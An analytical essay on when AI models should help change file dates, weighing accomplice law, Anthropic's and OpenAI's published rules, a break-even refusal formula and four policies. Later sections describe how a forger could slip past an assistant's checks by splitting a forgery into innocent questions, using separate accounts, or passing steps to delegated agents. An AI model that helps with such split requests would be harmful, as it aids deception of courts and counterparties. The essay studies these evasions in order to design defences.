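English judges have been less forgiving of sellers who know that a buyer plans to commit a crime. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge clerk told a lorry driver that his load of coal was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the clerk gave him the ticket that let him leave. The court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the offence. Mr Justice Devlin remarked that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder may care only about the price and still be an accomplice. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foresight of the crime is only evidence of that intent. A seller who doesn't care whether the buyer succeeds can therefore still be convicted, but only if a jury is satisfied that he had that intent.

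Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of assisting a crime that never happens. A person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime while intending to assist it, or while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. If the user with the contract decides not to alter the file, someone who knowingly explained how may still be guilty. Because the offence doesn't depend on whether the help had any effect, there is little room to argue that the user would have found the method anyway. The Act does allow a defence of acting reasonably, and a court considering it must look at factors including how serious the expected crime was and what purpose the helper claims to have had.

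Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer an article either knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending that somebody will use it to commit fraud. "Article" includes programs and electronic data. ExifTool is not designed for fraud, and Harvey doesn't publish it with that intention, so publishing it is not an offence under the Act. But a person who changes the date on a contract file for somebody else, knowing that it will be used to deceive a court, has arguably adapted an article for use in fraud, even though the original file and the tool were both ordinary.

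Together, these rules make a supplier's liability increase with what it knows about the particular buyer and with any sign that it wants the wrong to succeed. Liability decreases the more ordinary the goods are. Ease of replacement matters mainly because ordinary goods are easy to replace, and it isn't a defence in its own right.

Legislators and judges wrote all of these rules for people and firms, and an assistant is neither. Nobody can prosecute it, and terms such as "intends" and "believes" have no settled meaning when applied to it. Its developer is a firm, but proving what a firm knew usually means finding a person in it who knew, and no employee reads most conversations before the assistant replies. But a firm can't always protect itself by arranging not to know. In a 2011 patent case, which Ochoa also discusses, the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge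 when a defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. It is unclear whether a developer that designed its assistant to disregard stated purposes would meet that description. Proving knowledge would not be difficult if a human clerk had read the message about the contract and typed out the command, because the message would show what the clerk knew.

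## Where should an assistant draw the line?

Courts haven't settled when a developer is liable for help its assistant gives a forger, so for now developers decide what their assistants should answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules relevant to the objection that an assistant's help adds nothing to free tools.

### Anthropic's thousand senders

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic released it in January 2026 and uses it directly in training, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. It lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Forging a document isn't on the list, so Claude has to weigh the benefits of a request to change a date against the possible harms. The constitution also holds Claude to a standard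 of honesty that rules out even white lies, but the standard covers only what Claude itself asserts. Whether Claude should help a user deceive somebody else depends on the harm.

The factors Anthropic asks Claude to weigh include how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly or only help someone who does. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class that a burglar attends. Another factor is counterfactual impact, which is close to marginal uplift; Anthropic's example is a request for freely available information. Anthropic therefore treats the availability of free tools as one consideration among several.

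Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining that 1,000 people send the same message. In their example, the senders ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Claude should probably explain, because most of them are curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find and gives the few with bad intentions little help. Since so many people send similar messages, each answer is in effect a policy towards all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result, and it can do others even if most senders mean harm.

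If a user instead asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, Claude should be more hesitant. Askell and Carlsmith add that giving the instructions readily "isn't in line with its character", even if the user could get them elsewhere. This reason is closer to Williams's point about integrity and has nothing to do with uplift. They treat a stated purpose similarly. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it, even though any woodcarving book has the method.

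Anthropic also tells Claude that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe, and that Claude needn't act as "the last line of defense", because Anthropic and the businesses that use its models have other safeguards. If someone falsifies a file's date, the remaining safeguard is usually whoever receives the file.

### OpenAI's rule on stated intent

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, has a more definite rule. An assistant should refuse to help a user who indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information in another context, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the assistant should normally assume good intentions and help.

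OpenAI illustrates the rule with a question whose answer is in any geometry textbook. An assistant should tell a user the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, about 4.2 cubic metres, but should refuse if the user wants the figure to buy enough explosive to build one. It would also break the rule by declining to help with the bomb and then giving the volume anyway. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't give the `touch` command, even with a warning, to someone who wants to change a contract's file date to deceive a court. OpenAI therefore gives up any deterrent effect that a warning given with the command might have had on that person.

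A version of the free-tool objection appears elsewhere in the Spec. An assistant may translate or reformat restricted text that a user supplies, partly because the user already has the text and partly because many other tools could do the same job. But this exception covers information, not actions, and it doesn't override the rule on illicit behaviour, so it wouldn't apply to the user with the contract.

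This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce no change to the rule in later updates, the most recent of which was in August 2026. The recommended form of refusal has changed since 2024, when OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version and gave "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to someone who wanted tips for getting away with shoplifting. In September 2025, OpenAI adopted what it calls safe completion, in which the assistant declines the harmful part and offers whatever safe help remains. In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The assistant should decline to help with that but offer to explain how to appeal an insurer's decision, and a bare refusal counts as a mistake.

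If the parties to the contract really did agree in March and sign in June, a good reply could offer to help them write a document that states both dates. The assistant could help the tenant find the original message to the landlord, or write a letter with today's date that describes what happened three months ago.

OpenAI also says that an assistant should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so it can't ask what the new date is for as an alternative to refusing. The rule makes some sense, because the question can feel like an accusation. But an assistant often needs to know why a date is wrong to correct it, as with the photographer's camera clock. Asking for that reason seems to comply with the rule, even if the answer reveals a forgery.

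### From the rules to the behaviour

These documents describe what the companies want, but their models don't always comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and explains why models miss it. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or teach something unintended, and it can't cover every situation users create.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models comply with the Model Spec. With help from models, they wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Spec, and at least one researcher reviewed each conversation. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, including its own, although Guo and Wolfe had checked the grading criteria against human judgments.

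The test has only two or three conversations for each clause, so it can't show how reliably a model follows the rule on illicit intent. The conversations were also simple and honest, with no agents and no attempts to trick the model. A forger is more likely to make the kind of request the test left out. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

Anthropic's constitution also doesn't govern the separate content filters that caused most refusals in the software vulnerability tests, so those filters can block a Claude user's request even when the constitution favours helping.

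### The break-even share

Numbers can make Anthropic's exercise more exact. Let *s* be the share of senders who mean to deceive, *u* the marginal uplift, *H* the harm that a successful deception does, and *k* the cost of a refusal to an honest user. Among any group of senders, refusing is better when

*s* × *u* × *H* > (1 − *s*) × *k*

The two sides are equal when *s* is

*k* / (*k* + *uH*)

This is the break-even share. If a larger share of the senders are deceivers, the assistant should refuse.

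Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people ask for a bare command and 1 per cent of them are forgers. The command raises a forger's chance of success by 0.01, a successful deception does $10,000 of harm, and a refusal costs an honest user $5 in lost time. Answering everybody adds 10 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $1,000 of harm, while refusing everybody costs the 990 honest users $4,950. On these assumptions, answering is better until forgers make up about 4.8 per cent of those asking.

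Suppose that 1,000 people ask for help making a backdated contract pass expert examination. Sixty per cent are forgers, and the rest are honest users, such as people who teach forensics or test detection software. The uplift is 0.10, and a refusal costs each honest user $20, because this help is harder to replace. Answering adds $600,000 of harm, while refusing costs $8,000. The break-even share of forgers is about 2 per cent, far below the 60 per cent assumed here.

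The ratio of harm to cost is about 370 times higher for the contract than for the bare command. The uplift is ten times higher, but the larger factor is the odds that a sender is a forger, which are about 150 times higher. Even if the uplift were as low as for the bare command, the contract's harm would be $60,000 against a cost of $8,000. Answering would be the better policy only if the uplift were below about 1 in 750. The free-tool objection therefore works well when nearly everyone who asks is honest, but when most are not, it holds only if the free tools are an almost perfect substitute for the assistant.

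Nobody has measured any of the four inputs. The evidence on *s* is indirect, and no trial has measured *u*. The loss *k* can be a few seconds or the only copy of a picture, and the harm *H* ranges from a late essay to a forged will. The result for the contract could hold despite large errors, since the harm is 75 times the loss. For the bare command, the loss is only about five times the harm, so a smaller error could reverse the answer. The table shows how the bare command's break-even share changes when one input changes.

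| Change to the bare-command example | Break-even share of forgers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| The uplift is 0.001 | 33% |
| A deception does $500 of harm | 50% |
| A deception does $100,000 of harm | 0.5% |
| A refusal costs an honest user $50 | 33% |
| 14 per cent of refused forgers give up | 1% |

The last row is based on the earlier assumption that a forger who goes elsewhere succeeds 28.5 per cent of the time. If more than about 14 per cent of refused forgers gave up, refusing would be the better policy even if only 1 per cent of senders were forgers. The true share who would give up is probably well below 14 per cent, judging by Kireyev's chat logs and how easy the command is to find. Answering still looks right, but this estimate is the weakest point in the case for it.

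The formula also counts a dollar lost by a victim the same as a dollar's worth of time lost by a user. Someone who thinks victims deserve extra weight because they never agreed to the risk can double *H*. The break-even share for the bare command then falls to about 2.4 per cent, which still favours answering.

### Four policies

A developer has options between answering every request about file dates and refusing them all. One is to have the assistant help with any standard utility, whatever the user says. Honest users are then never refused or made to explain private reasons, and the assistant can still warn a user who describes a plan to forge something. But once a user has described a forgery, helping has no benefit that would justify making it even slightly easier. The policy also has no clear stopping point, because forgers and photographers use the same utilities, and help with enough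 ordinary commands, applied to the right files, amounts to help with making a forgery's dates consistent.

A second option is to help unless a deceptive purpose is evident, which is roughly what both companies' rules require. This option uses the user's own account of the task, the one thing an assistant has that a manual lacks. It turns away few honest people as long as "evident" means that the user has stated the purpose or that the files plainly show it. Critics can object that it only teaches forgers to keep quiet about their purpose. A forger gains very little by doing so if they only get a bare command, but gains more if they get help making several documents agree.

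Alternatively, the assistant could give anyone the command but refuse to help make dates consistent or explain how to evade forensic detection. This restricts the help that adds the most beyond free tools, and a forger can't get around it by not stating a purpose. Read literally, though, the rule would stop the assistant from helping a family put the same year in both metadata formats of a scanned photograph, which ExifTool can do by itself. A better rule would allow any correction within one file and withhold help only with making separate documents agree on a false date or with hiding the change.

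Even that version needs a way to recognise honest work on several files, such as an archive trying to restore dates after a bad backup. Honest corrections usually have a source for the right date, such as a catalogue, a file name or a known clock error. The assistant needs that source to do the job, so it can ask for it and work from it. A forger typically has only the date the documents are supposed to show. Some forgers will invent a source, but they then have to supply a plausible one for each file.

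An assistant should also make an exception for defensive questions. OpenAI says an assistant should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to watch for, without giving detailed instructions, even though a thief could ask the same question. An assistant should likewise tell a landlord who asks how to recognise a backdated letter which kinds of records to compare.

The most cautious option is to decline any change to documents that may serve as evidence. This protects the files where a false date can do the most damage, and the assistant doesn't have to judge whether the user is honest. It also keeps honest people from hurting their own case by altering evidence. But almost any file could become evidence. Wedding pictures, for example, would matter if a guest fell at the reception and sued. The policy is workable only if it is limited to files that are already part of a dispute or an investigation,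 or that the user says will be.

### Where the policies disagree

The table gives the assistant's response to four requests under each policy in its better version.

| Request | Any standard utility | Unless deception is evident | Command only | No changes to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date a folder of scanned family photographs | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Set one file's modified time, with no reason given | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless the file is plainly in dispute |
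| Make a contract signed in June look as if it dates from March, for a court | Helps | Refuses | Gives the command | Refuses |
| As an agent, make the dates match in a folder of litigation papers | Changes the files | Depends on what the papers show | Makes only the changes it is told to make | Leaves the originals alone |

All four policies handle the scanned photographs easily, although the command-only policy would fail this case if applied literally. The cautious policy would also fail it if it covered everything that might one day be evidence, since family pictures sometimes support an inheritance or immigration claim.

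When a user doesn't explain why they want a file's date changed, the assistant knows almost nothing about the situation, and by the break-even calculation, it should help. It can also mention that the file has other dates and that the command will overwrite the old date, and offer to keep a note of the old date. A lecture about fraud would be out of place. Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary warnings and unfounded suspicion among the things that make Claude worse.

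In the contract case, two of the four policies give the forger a command that was already free, and the other two don't. The calculation supports refusing, and the assistant should say plainly what it won't do. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be open about any part of a task it declines. They reject quietly giving a worse answer, though people in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred that to a flat refusal.

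The contract case is harder when the user is honest. Suppose the contract really was signed in March, but copying it to a new laptop gave the file today's creation date, and the user wants the old date back before the hearing. Nothing in the message shows deception, so under the second policy the assistant would help. But the change would not help the user, because a restored date proves nothing about when the contract was signed, and traces of the change could make a genuine document look forged. It would be better for the assistant to suggest leaving the file alone, finding the email that first carried it, and writing down when the copying took place. The cautious policy does best in this case, because the honest user loses almost nothing if the assistant refuses to change the date. If *k* falls to $1 while the uplift stays at 0.01, the break-even share drops to about 1 per cent, so a forger's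 ability to tell the same story becomes a sufficient reason to refuse.

Suppose a paralegal asks an agent to change the dates on a folder of litigation files to match a case index, so that they sort properly. The request is innocent, but carrying it out literally would overwrite dates that the other side may be entitled to examine. An agent could do similar damage by opening and resaving the files for a different task. The agent can put the papers in order by adding the index dates to the names of working copies or by sorting a separate list.

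Under OpenAI's rules, an agent should likewise stay within the scope the user agreed to, prefer reversible actions, make backups before irreversible ones and keep a record of what it did. Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a higher standard for things it does without instructions than for things a user requested. So if an agent sets one date as instructed and then notices that a second document conflicts with it, changing the second document too would be worse than making the first change. The agent should report the conflict and leave the second document alone.

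No single policy handles all four requests well. The best starting point is to help unless deception is evident, since that suits the large majority of requests. To cover most of the remaining cases, the assistant should also ask for a source before making several documents show the same date, and never alter the originals of files already in dispute. These additions would sometimes inconvenience an archivist or a lawyer, but both can usually name a source or work on a copy.

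### Requests in innocent-looking parts

A forger can avoid stating a purpose by splitting the task into separate questions. They might ask in one message how to set a file's modified time, in the next which dates a PDF contains, and in a third how email programs record when a message arrived. An assistant should answer any of these questions if the user asks only that one.

Askell and Carlsmith suggest that thinking in terms of policies can help with such requests. The assistant can consider who would send the whole series of messages instead of judging each one separately. Suppose 1 per cent of the people who ask the first question are forgers. If half of the forgers but only 5 per cent of the honest users go on to ask how to keep anyone from noticing the change, forgers make up about 9 per cent of those who ask the second question. That is above the break-even share for either kind of help.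 If the same proportions of each group go on to ask a third question, forgers make up about half of those who ask it.

Questions about hiding the change are a warning sign, but a large number of questions is not one in itself. The wedding photographer may ask about the capture time, then the modified time, then the time zone, because each answer fixes only part of the problem. If honest users ask follow-up questions as often as forgers do, the share of forgers stays at 1 per cent however long the conversation gets. Once a user has said that the date is false, the assistant should take that into account for the rest of the conversation. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to stay wary even if the user then claims to have been joking.

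To split the task into separate questions, a forger has to know which records exist. People who can do this unaided already have much of what they would gain from help with making the dates consistent. But a beginner can first ask what dates a document normally carries, which is a fair and useful question, and then ask about each one. The assistant still gives that person some help, though less than if it planned the changes and checked them against each other.

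If a forger spreads related questions over separate conversations, an assistant with no memory of the earlier ones can't connect them. The provider could look for patterns across an account, but it would have to search many photographers' conversations to find a few forgers, who could easily evade this by using two accounts or two companies. According to OpenAI, misuse that depends on what a user later does with an answer is mainly a matter for its usage policies and monitoring. For most false dates, accepting that some split requests will succeed seems better than treating every question about metadata as part of a forgery.

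An agent with a large task may split it among other agents, each with its own instructions, without anyone meaning to hide anything. An agent told only to set one invoice's date to 3 March can't tell that the invoice supports a backdated contract, but the agent that gave the instruction has read the whole request. OpenAI requires an agent that delegates work to keep its helpers within the scope the user agreed to, but a helper can stay within that scope and still complete one step of a forgery. The check for deception therefore has to happen before the first agent divides the work.
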